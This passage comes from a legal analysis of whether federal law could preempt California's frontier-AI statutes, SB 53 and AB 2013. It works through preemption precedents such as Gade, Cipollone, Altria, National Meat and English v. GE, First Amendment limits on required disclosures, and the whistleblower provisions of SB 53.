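A trial judge upheld most of this, reasoning that the acts had a legitimate and substantial purpose apart from job safety, since more skilled operators would have fewer accidents and so protect the public too. The judge struck down only the rule that training take place in Illinois, because it did nothing for public safety. The federal appeals court disagreed with this approach and wrote that Illinois could not regulate workers' safety "under the guise of environmental regulation".

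The Supreme Court affirmed the appeals court by five votes to four, but the five did not agree on the kind of preemption involved. Justice O'Connor, writing on this point for a plurality of four, relied on implied conflict preemption rather than field preemption. She found a conflict with Congress's aim of having employers and workers face only one set of rules on each safety issue, even though an employer could have obeyed both governments by meeting the stricter requirement. Under the federal act, a state that wanted to regulate an issue covered by an OSHA standard could submit its own plan for federal approval and take over regulation of that issue. About half the states had approved plans, but Illinois did not. O'Connor thought the approval process would make little sense if states could add their own rules without using it.

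She acknowledged in a footnote that the plurality could "as easily" have said that each federal standard preempts the field for the issue it covers. Justice Kennedy supplied the fifth vote, but he thought the plurality had stretched conflict preemption too far and found instead that the act's text expressly preempted the state laws. Justice Souter, writing for the four dissenters, noted that the plurality's kind of conflict preemption works much like field preemption in practice. He didn't think Congress had shown clearly enough, under any of these theories, that it intended to displace the state laws.

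Five justices rejected Illinois's argument about its second aim, because Kennedy joined that part of O'Connor's opinion. They held that a state law that "directly, substantially, and specifically" regulates workplace safety is a workplace safety standard, whatever else it is for. Otherwise, a state could go beyond the federal standards simply by announcing another purpose. According to the opinion's syllabus, the U.S. Supreme Court looks at a law's effects as well as the purpose the legislature professes. Illinois also described its licenses as a precondition to employment rather than a safety rule. O'Connor replied that by this reasoning the federal training rules wouldn't be safety rules either.

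The five justices treated generally applicable laws differently. O'Connor gave traffic and fire safety laws as examples. Such laws can have a direct and substantial effect on workers' safety, but they would generally survive if they don't conflict with OSHA standards, because they regulate workers "simply as members of the general public". On similar reasoning, SB 53 would have trouble qualifying as generally applicable. It covers only companies that train models above a computing threshold, so it is more like a licensing law for hazardous-waste crews than a fire code. Adding legislative findings about consumers wouldn't change which companies it covers.

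Both subject and purpose mattered in *Gade*. The federal act concerned safety at work, so declaring a workplace safety aim would have been enough to put a state law at risk of preemption. However, a different or additional aim couldn't save a law that directly regulated safety at work. California's economic aim did help it in *Pacific Gas*, but that law stayed outside the core of the federal field.

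The workplace safety act also let states regulate any issue on which no federal standard was in effect, whereas in *Napier* the railroad commission's power to regulate was enough to keep states out even though the commission had not used it. Congress could write an AI statute either way. Under the workplace model, a state duty to publish test results could remain in force until a federal agency set its own standard on the issue.

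### One disclosure duty under two federal fields

Suppose a state law requires every frontier developer to publish the results of the tests it ran on a new model before release. Some tests measure how accurately the model answers legal and medical questions, and others measure whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The law doesn't specify which tests to run. The only reason given in its findings is that customers need the results to choose between products.

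Suppose also that Congress has expressly reserved a field and no savings clause covers this duty. Congress might reserve "catastrophic-risk safety", meaning state regulation meant to protect the public against catastrophic risk from frontier models. Or it might reserve "frontier model development", meaning state regulation, for any reason, of how companies train, test and release these models. Both definitions are hypothetical. The table shows the likely result for three versions of the state's duty.

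| What developers must publish, and why | Field of catastrophic-risk safety | Field of frontier model development |
|---|---|---|
| All test results, to reduce catastrophic risk | Almost certainly preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| All test results, to inform customers | Uncertain | Probably preempted |
| Accuracy results only, to inform customers | Probably survives | Probably preempted |

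Under the catastrophic-risk field, the state's reason matters. A court could accept that customers want to know how accurate a model is, and publishing accuracy scores has little to do with preventing mass casualties. The requirement to publish weapons results is harder to defend. The developer would argue that it affects safety decisions, since a company that must reveal every result might run fewer tests or choose less revealing ones. The state would answer that it doesn't require any test, set any threshold or prevent any release. The outcome could depend on whether the court adopted the effect test and how much influence on safety decisions it thought was enough for preemption, which is what Thomas and Sotomayor disagreed about.

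If the preempted field is model development, the court would not need to decide whether the state's consumer aim was sincere, because testing is within that field and *Napier* makes the state's different purpose irrelevant. Even the duty to publish accuracy scores would probably be preempted. The state's best remaining argument would be that publishing a result is separate from running a test and is part of selling a model rather than developing one. Sotomayor's dissent supports that argument, but the majority's treatment of warnings weakens it. Kagan would presumably ask whether the federal agency could make publication a condition of release.

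The federal definition of the reserved field can therefore matter more than the label the state puts on its law. Replacing a safety aim with a consumer aim moves the duty from the first row of the table to the second. That gives the state a chance if Congress reserves catastrophic-risk safety, but almost no help if it reserves frontier model development. Changing the federal definition has a larger effect on the duty to publish accuracy scores. The same duty would probably be preempted if Congress reserved frontier model development, but would probably survive if it reserved catastrophic-risk safety.

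A subject-defined field can sometimes be better for states, though. Suppose a state requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and openly says it fears terrorists will use frontier models to design a pathogen. The law doesn't regulate how anyone trains, tests or releases a model, so it would probably be outside the development field despite its safety aim. Under the catastrophic-risk field, a challenger could cite the same statement of purpose as evidence that the law is preempted. The state would have to answer, as Virginia did about uranium mining, that the activity it regulates is outside the federal field's core.

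If federal law occupied the field of model development, a state would therefore have little reason to disguise a safety aim. It would do better to regulate an activity outside model development or write a rule that applies to businesses generally. A general rule might still be preempted, because the Court in *Gade* protected generally applicable laws under a statute about occupational standards, and a court might read a federal AI statute differently.

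## Safety disclosures as consumer information

Consumer protection is the most familiar kind of state law that applies to businesses generally. Every state forbids deceptive trade practices, and states regulated what sellers tell buyers long before computers existed. If Congress reserved frontier AI safety regulation for the federal government, a state could argue that its disclosure rules are consumer protection. It could argue this for a law like SB 53 as written, or pass a new law about what buyers need to know.

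### Why buyers might need safety facts

A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records, or a software company that builds a product on one, can't see how the developer trained the model and can't cheaply repeat the developer's tests. Some of the information these customers want is also safety information, such as how often the model fails to follow instructions or how easily an outsider can get around its restrictions. A company whose product fails in these ways may lose business and face lawsuits, so it has a commercial interest in this information, even if the same information matters to people who worry about mass casualties.

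A federal judge has accepted this kind of reasoning about another California AI law. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) makes developers of generative AI systems publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics that include the data's sources and whether it contains personal information. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a request from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block the law. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasoned that the summaries help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. For example, a consumer may want to know whether a model was trained on medical or scientific data. Bernal was deciding a free speech claim and had no reason to consider field preemption, but a judge who accepts that buyers care about training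 data would probably accept that they care about test results too.

The framing also has some political support. The White House's March 2026 recommendations would leave consumer protection and fraud to the states, according to *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*, from the legal newsletter lawsnap.

Lawyers sometimes overstate the case for consumer framing. The law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* observes that courts routinely defer to states that can plausibly describe a law as consumer protection, but it is discussing the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine against state laws that unduly burden interstate trade. Courts applying that doctrine weigh a law's local benefits against its burdens, so a good consumer purpose counts in the state's favor. Courts do no such weighing in field preemption cases. In *Napier*, the Supreme Court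 accepted that cab curtains would protect the crews' health but still struck down the requirement.

### Three designs for a consumer law

A state could write the rule in at least three ways:

- A publication duty orders developers to publish facts that the state specifies, such as a model's intended uses or its test results. SB 53's transparency report is one.
- A deception ban forbids false or misleading statements but doesn't order anyone to speak. SB 53 has a narrow one about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework. State consumer laws have broad ones that cover nearly all trade.
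- Promise enforcement holds a developer to safety commitments that it has already published, such as a commitment to run certain tests before each release.

Enforcing a company's promises overlaps with banning deception, because a company that publishes a commitment and ignores it may be misleading its customers. But a customer can also sue over a broken promise for breach of contract or warranty, without showing that anyone was deceived. Courts have sometimes treated these claims more favorably than deception claims.

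SB 53 contains a form of promise enforcement, since California can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. But the law also requires the developer to write the framework and lists what it must cover. Under pure promise enforcement, the developer would decide whether to publish any commitments.

### Cigarette advertising and the duty not to deceive

The best evidence on how these designs would fare comes from cigarette regulation. Federal law has required a health warning on every pack since 1966. In 1969, Congress barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carried the federal warning. This express preemption clause applied to state rules with a particular reason (smoking and health) and a particular subject (advertising or promotion).

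Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's suit against the cigarette companies reached the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). The justices could not agree on a majority opinion about the 1969 clause. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, went through the family's claims one at a time:

- The companies' advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings. Federal law preempted this claim for the years after 1969, because it would have required exactly what the clause forbade states to require.
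- The advertising played down the danger and so undid the effect of the federal warning. Federal law preempted this one as well. Stevens saw a ban on soothing images as the other side of a duty to warn.
- The companies lied about material facts. This claim survived, because it rested on a general duty not to deceive.
- The companies broke express warranties in their advertising. This claim survived too. A company that gives a warranty chooses its terms, so Stevens reasoned that the company had imposed the requirement on itself and the state had not.

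Three other justices would have let all the claims proceed, and two would have held that the 1969 clause preempted all of them.

The claims match the three designs fairly well. A publication duty resembles the failed claim about missing warnings, a deception ban resembles the claim about lies, and promise enforcement resembles the warranty claim. The failure of the claim about playing down the danger suggests that not every rule about misleading impressions would survive preemption. If a state sued a developer because its cheerful marketing made customers forget about catastrophic risk, a court could treat the suit as an attempt to impose a duty to warn.

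The family's claim that the companies had concealed facts also survived in part. Stevens allowed it where state law required disclosure other than through advertising, such as a duty to report facts about smoking and health to a state agency. That exception came from the words "advertising or promotion" in the federal statute. A state could use the same argument only if Congress left a similar gap in an AI statute.

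Sixteen years later, a majority adopted Stevens's approach in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Altria Grp., Inc. v. Good* (2008). Three Maine smokers had accused Philip Morris of presenting light cigarettes as less harmful than they were. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, the smokers argued that people who smoked light cigarettes took in as much tar and nicotine as they would from ordinary ones, and that the company knew this. Tobacco Control Laws' *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* reports that the trial judge threw the case out because he thought it was really a smoking-and-health claim. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Stevens wrote that the smokers relied on Maine's unfair trade practices statute, whose duty not to deceive was not "based on" smoking and health.

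Stevens looked at the source of the legal duty, not the topic of the statement, so it did not matter that the alleged lie was about tar. Maine's statute applied to sellers of mattresses as well as cigarettes, and the state had not written it with health in mind. The New York Times noted that lower courts had struggled to apply Stevens's distinction, and that he had conceded in 1992 that it lacked "theoretical elegance".

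Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, would have applied a different test. As the Federalist Society summarizes it, federal law would preempt any claim that imposes an obligation "because of the effect of smoking upon health". A lie about tar matters to smokers because tar makes them ill, so the Maine claim would have failed.

The choice between these tests could decide an AI case. Suppose a developer tells customers that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, while its own tests show that it can. Under Stevens's test, a state could sue under its general deception statute even if Congress had preempted state requirements "based on catastrophic risk". Under Thomas's test, the state would have to show that the lie mattered for some other reason, perhaps because business customers had bought a product that exposed them to liability. *Altria* is still the law, but none of the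 five justices in the majority remains on the Court. Stevens also relied on the presumption against preemption, which the Court wrote in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it would not apply when a federal statute has an express preemption clause.

### How general the deception law has to be

A state can't get the benefit of *Altria* just by putting a rule in its consumer code. In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), Massachusetts had used its power over unfair and deceptive practices to ban outdoor cigarette advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Supreme Court held that the cigarette labeling act preempted the ban. Stevens explained in *Altria* that the Massachusetts rules came from a general consumer statute like Maine's, but targeted advertising that tempted children to smoke, whether or not the advertising was false.

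SB 53's ban on false statements falls between the Massachusetts rules and the Maine statute. It forbids only false and misleading statements, which helps California. But it covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, so a court could easily find that the ban is based on catastrophic risk. California would have a stronger case against preemption if it used its general Unfair Competition Law against the same lie. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 per violation instead of $1 million, although courts have sometimes counted each affected customer as a separate violation. States would not need new legislation to take this approach. According to lawsnap, Connecticut's attorney general issued an advisory stating that the state's existing consumer protection law covers AI, and Oregon and New Jersey issued similar guidance.

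Congress can preempt even a fully general deception law if it uses broad enough language. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempts state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), frequent flyers sued under the Illinois consumer fraud statute and for breach of contract after the airline changed its program and reduced the value of miles they had already earned. The Supreme Court held that the Act preempted the consumer fraud claim because the Illinois statute would let the state police how airlines market their services. It allowed the contract claim because enforcing the contract would only hold the airline to terms it had set itself.

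*Altria* protects a general deception ban from a preemption clause like the one for cigarettes, but probably not from one like the clause for airlines. Contract and warranty claims that enforce a company's promises have survived both kinds of clause, which helps a state that has to plan before Congress has chosen the wording of its clause. However, these claims depend on customers having a contract that includes the safety promise, and few people who read a developer's published safety framework could show that they have one.

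### Rewriting a development rule as a sales rule

A state might try to strengthen a publication duty by attaching it to sales. It would forbid anyone to sell access to a frontier model in the state unless the developer had met certain conditions, rather than tell developers how to build models. California tried to regulate slaughterhouses this way.

In 2008, an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows that were too sick or injured to walk. California responded with a law that barred slaughterhouses from buying or butchering animals that could not walk, required them to euthanize such animals immediately, and banned the sale of the meat. Federal rules, however, allowed a slaughterhouse to hold a pig that could not walk, have a federal inspector examine it, and butcher it if the inspector found no disease. The federal meat inspection statute preempted state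 requirements for the premises, facilities and operations of inspected slaughterhouses that were "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a unanimous Supreme Court held that federal law preempted California's ban on selling the meat. California and its supporters had argued that the sales ban, at least, had nothing to do with a slaughterhouse's operations because it applied only after the butchering. Justice Kagan wrote that the ban existed to make slaughterhouses handle live animals as the rest of the law required. If it escaped preemption, she wrote, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it, which would "make a mockery" of the federal preemption clause.

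*National Meat* is the clearest warning for a state converting safety standards into consumer standards. Suppose Congress reserved the regulation of frontier model development to the federal government, and a state then banned the sale of any model whose developer had not tested its ability to help with biological weapons. Whatever the state found about consumers, the ban would regulate testing just as the meat ban regulated the treatment of pigs.

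A duty to publish information is less exposed to preemption, because a developer can often comply without changing how it builds or tests anything. But a law that requires sellers to publish "the results of a biological weapons test" forces every seller to run one. The effect on development is smaller if sellers must publish the results of whatever tests they have run and state plainly when they have run none. A court that followed *Kurns* might still object to that effect, but a consumer law is more likely to survive if it requires only information that already exists.

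### What the law is aimed at

*Oneok v. Learjet* (2015) gives states a better argument. The Natural Gas Act gives a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale gas sales and leaves retail sales to the states. The aircraft maker Learjet and other large users bought gas at retail directly from interstate pipelines. They claimed that the pipeline companies had pushed up prices in both markets by reporting false trades to the publications that compile price indexes. The commission had investigated the same false reports. The pipeline companies argued that only the commission could regulate the reports because they affected wholesale prices.

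Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, held that the field did not cover the buyers' claims under state antitrust law. One practice could affect both markets, so he thought the effect on wholesale prices could not settle the question. A court should look at "the target at which the state law *aims*", and these suits were aimed at the retail prices the buyers had paid. Antitrust laws are generally applicable, which also helped the states.

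The facts of *Oneok* resemble a suit over false safety claims more than most preemption cases do. The companies were accused of putting false information into the market, and a general state law still applied even though a federal agency was policing the same falsehoods. A state could argue from *Oneok* that its deception statute targets dishonest selling and reaches frontier developers only because they sell things.

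The argument is much weaker for a publication duty. SB 53 requires transparency reports specifically from frontier developers, so a challenger could argue that the law targets them. A state could extend the duty to every company that sells software, but it would then have to drop most of the useful questions, such as those about cyberattack tests, because many of those companies would have no results to report.

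A state can't change what a law "aims" at just by writing better findings. The year after *Oneok*, in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Court considered a Maryland program meant to get a new power plant built. That was a legitimate state goal, but the program guaranteed the plant a price different from the one set in the federally supervised wholesale auction. The Court held that federal law preempted the program because it acted directly on wholesale prices, which Congress had reserved for federal regulation.

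Justice Scalia, joined in dissent by Chief Justice Roberts, objected that *Oneok* let states regulate a practice already under federal control as long as they had a different purpose. Justice Breyer's answer depended on the Natural Gas Act, which Congress had carefully drafted to preserve state power over retail sales. He also left open whether the antitrust suits would conflict with federal rules. *Oneok* would be very useful to the states if a federal AI statute divided power between the two governments, perhaps giving one control over development and the other control over sales. If Congress instead reserved all disclosure by frontier developers to the federal government, state laws would have little retail activity left to regulate.

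### What the First Amendment lets a state demand

A publication duty that survived preemption would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, because the state would be making companies speak. This is true whether or not Congress ever passes a preemption statute. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that a court might apply:

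- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it seldom wins.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, roughly speech connected to a sale. It comes from *Central Hudson* (1980). The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
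- Review under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is the most lenient. It applies to required disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and many readers would not have known that costs and fees are different. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about the terms of his services.

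Nearly everyone agrees that a state can require a disclosure to correct a half-truth in an advertisement. Courts disagree about whether the lenient test also covers disclosures that don't correct anything. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have applied it to warnings about cigarettes, sugar and cell phone radiation, and to country-of-origin labels on meat. They also describe a minority view that would limit the test to disclosures that prevent deception. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to abortion notices required of crisis pregnancy centers, which gave companies more room to argue that a disclosure is "controversial".

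The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has made that argument easier to make. AB 587, a 2022 California law, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A trial judge upheld the requirement under *Zauderer* because companies only had to identify their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), holding that the reports on those categories were not commercial speech and that requiring them likely failed strict scrutiny. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and explain how they enforce them, without reference to the state's categories.

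The Ninth Circuit suggested that California might instead ask a company for a sample of removed posts without asking why it removed them. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, notes that the court acknowledged its alternatives might also be unconstitutional, and questions whether they are alternatives at all. The case gives drafters some reason to require raw facts rather than explanations, but little certainty that either requirement would be upheld.

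SB 53's framework looks uncomfortably like an AB 587 report. The state names a contested concept, catastrophic risk, and makes the company explain how it defines thresholds and what it does about them. California could reply that weapons and cyberattacks are less politically charged than hate speech, but that might not be enough. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a requirement to report on the risks online services pose to children, because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. In other cases, scientific disagreement about a cancer risk was enough to make a warning controversial, and experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI.

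### Facts about a company and predictions about the world

The Ninth Circuit drew a clearer line on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only which claims were likely to succeed.

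A divided Ninth Circuit panel refused to block SB 253's requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated these figures as commercial speech because they were company facts relevant to investment, and wrote that they "function like product warnings in capital markets". The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, and the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

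The panel, however, thought disclosures of emissions by suppliers and customers were too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech. The financial risk reports also failed. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these reports would make companies predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

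The contents of SB 53 are easy to sort in the same way. A model's release date, intended uses and restrictions are facts about the company's own product. Its score on a test that the company ran is probably such a fact too. An assessment of whether the model could contribute to fifty deaths is a prediction that depends heavily on what people outside the company might do with the model. The parts of SB 53 that are most informative about catastrophic risk are therefore the most vulnerable under *Sanchez*.

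Reframing can also make a disclosure law harder to defend under the First Amendment. Under intermediate or strict scrutiny, the state has to name the interest its law serves and show that the law serves it. For a frontier AI law, the strongest interest is preventing mass casualties. But if Congress had reserved protection against catastrophic risk, a state that named this interest in its defense would give the developer an argument for preemption. To avoid this, the state would have to rely on its interest in informing consumers, and Bernal noted in the AB 2013 case that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest. In *Sanchez*, by contrast, California could rely on both investors' need for information and cutting emissions, and the court credited studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

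A state could present its publication duty as a measure against deception, which would fit both *Altria* and *Zauderer*, but it would need to collect evidence of misleading safety claims by AI developers before it passed the law. California made a similar argument in *Sanchez*, and Morrison Foerster reports that the court rejected it because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

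### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first test of these rules on an AI disclosure law. The company sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It claimed that the law compelled speech and also took its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj recounts in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026).

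Bernal's order of March 4, 2026 is the latest ruling on the law. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute was meant to influence what models produce. He held that the summaries were likely commercial speech. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would do so later, for instance by proving that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

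xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves an important interest in public transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which argues for relaxed review of any law that gives people accurate information about commercial products. On November 18, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse Bernal, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

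Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears among legal experts that a broad ruling for xAI could undo AI transparency laws well beyond this one. *Sanchez* makes the worst outcome for California somewhat less likely, because Ninth Circuit panels generally have to follow the court's earlier published decisions and a company's training data is a fact about its own operations. xAI can still argue that the link between training data and a purchase is weaker than the link between emissions and investment. A decision either way would not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

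### Why enforcing existing promises is safest

Promise enforcement is the safest of the three designs, followed closely by a general deception ban, for much the same reason under both preemption and compelled-speech law. Under a publication duty, the state decides which facts frontier developers must reveal, and the more it decides, the more the duty resembles regulation of the reserved field and the more speech it compels. Both a general deception ban and promise enforcement let a developer stay silent, and promise enforcement also lets it write the standard that a court will apply.

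The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. A developer could object that its safety framework is a contribution to public debate rather than advertising. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued it over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, which remains open outside California.

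Enforcing only the promises that developers make is safer from preemption, but the public then learns only what developers choose to publish. It may even lead them to say less. A company that expects lawsuits over its commitments has good reason to promise to "test responsibly" rather than to run a named test before every release and hold back any model that fails, because the specific promise is easier to break and a breach is easier to prove. SB 53's framework duty now limits this kind of retreat. Promise enforcement would also mostly miss models that a company uses only internally, since there are no buyers to mislead.

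A federal statute could reduce the problem if it required developers to publish their own frameworks, since a state could then sue over false statements in them. The state would still have to show that the company had deceived its customers, not only a federal agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted state claims that a company had lied to a federal agency to get a medical device approved, because the agency itself is responsible for policing fraud against it.

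A state that wants to guarantee consumers some information could pair its general deception law with a short duty to publish only facts that a developer already has about a model it sells. SB 53's basic transparency report is close to this, though it would still be vulnerable to preemption if Congress reserved disclosure or model development for federal regulation.

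## Whistleblower protection as employment law

Consumer law can do little about a model that a company uses only internally, because nobody buys it. But the company's employees know about it and may be the only people able to warn anyone. States have long regulated how employers treat their workers, so a state could defend the whistleblower rights in a law like SB 53 as ordinary employment law. It could cite a unanimous Supreme Court decision about nuclear safety, the same federal field in which New York's Hudson River ban failed.

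### A laboratory technician's complaints

Vera English worked as a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, from 1972 to 1984. The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990) began in February 1984, when she complained to the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about what she saw as safety violations, including her coworkers' failure to clean up radioactive spills.

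The company didn't fix the problem to her satisfaction. When an earlier shift left a work table contaminated with uranium, she deliberately left it uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. A few days later she showed her supervisor that the spots were still there, and work stopped while the laboratory was inspected and cleaned. General Electric then charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination and moved her to other work. It told her she would lose her job unless she found, within 90 days, a position at the plant away from nuclear materials. She didn't, and her employment ended on July 30.

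Federal law already offered her a remedy. Section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which Congress added in 1978, forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers for reporting safety violations. At the time, a worker had 30 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who had 90 days to investigate, hold a hearing and decide. A worker who won could get her job back, with back pay, compensation and legal costs. An administrative law judge found that General Electric had violated section 210. But English had filed her complaint in August, more than 30 days after the company's final decision on May 15, so the secretary dismissed it as too late.

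In 1987, she sued General Electric under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. She said the company had removed her from the laboratory under guard, given her degrading make-work, called her paranoid, kept her under constant surveillance and isolated her from coworkers even at lunch. The trial judge thought she had a valid state claim but dismissed it as conflicting with section 210, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, allowing her to pursue the claim.

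### Why the state remedy was outside the nuclear field

General Electric argued that the nuclear safety field included everything section 210 covered, so states could not provide their own remedies for retaliation against nuclear whistleblowers. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, replied that under this theory a state could not prosecute an assault by thugs whom a nuclear company had hired to attack a whistleblower at work. He could not believe Congress had intended that. He also agreed with the trial judge that section 210's "paramount" purpose was to protect employees, and noted that Congress had put the Labor Department, not the NRC, in charge of enforcing it.

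English, with the federal government's support, argued that a state law was outside the field whenever it had a nonsafety rationale. Blackmun rejected that too, writing that either a law's purpose or its actual effect on nuclear safety could place it in the field. The effect had to be "some direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety by those who build or run nuclear facilities. The Hudson River ban was later preempted under this test. Blackmun had no doubt that minimum wage and child labor laws would survive, even though they affect how a plant spends money that might otherwise go to safety.

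Blackmun conceded that damages for retaliation could influence safety decisions. If punishing whistleblowers becomes expensive, a company might change its safety policies in response to their complaints instead. But he thought this effect was not direct or substantial enough to preempt English's claim. He mainly compared her case to *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Court had allowed a claim for punitive damages after plutonium escaped from a nuclear facility. Those damages would punish the safety failure itself, whereas English sought damages for how the company treated her after she complained. Blackmun thought it would be odd for Congress to allow the plutonium claim and forbid hers.

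The decision helps AI whistleblower statutes less than it helps claims like English's. She relied on a general rule about outrageous conduct that was plainly not motivated by safety, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state could write a whistleblower law just for nuclear plants. The comparison with *Silkwood* also depends on Congress leaving injury claims to the states. If a federal AI statute preempted state claims for harm caused by frontier models, a developer could argue that the comparison no longer supports allowing retaliation claims.

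### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude many engineers and all outside evaluators. Protected employees may report to the state attorney general and federal authorities, among others, but not to journalists or, more surprisingly, to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own incident reports.

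Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger, rather than a violation of the law's transparency rules, is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger results from a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) contrasts this with the law for federal government employees, which has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades without requiring a catastrophic risk.

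The chapter covers more models than the rest of SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, meaning general-purpose models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

Developers may not use contracts or internal policies to prevent protected reports. This addresses a problem the industry already had. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

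SB 53 allows attorney's fees, shifts the burden of proof to the company, and lets a covered employee ask for a temporary court order before trial. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. The order remains in force during an appeal. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. But SB 53's civil penalties don't apply to retaliation, so enforcement depends largely on employees being willing to sue.

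Large developers must also provide the anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least quarterly. They need not share these with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nonetheless credits SB 53 with recognizing that employees need a secure way to raise concerns.

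### Banning retaliation and running a reporting channel

If Congress reserved protection against catastrophic risk to the federal government, California would defend the ban on retaliation by citing *English*. A developer would reply that SB 53 has the safety purpose that English's claim lacked. The California Legislature titled the chapter "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models", and its findings describe whistleblower protection as a way to increase transparency. A legislative bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, describes the beneficiaries as "employees reporting AI safety violations".

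California's best answer is Blackmun's reading of section 210. Congress passed that section for a single industry and wanted to encourage safety reports, yet he still found that its main purpose was protecting employees. SB 53's chapter is in the Labor Code, and its remedies go to workers. But Blackmun was explaining why a federal remedy did not enlarge the federal field, not deciding whether a state could pass a similar law. The ban has a reasonable chance of surviving, though *English* doesn't guarantee it.

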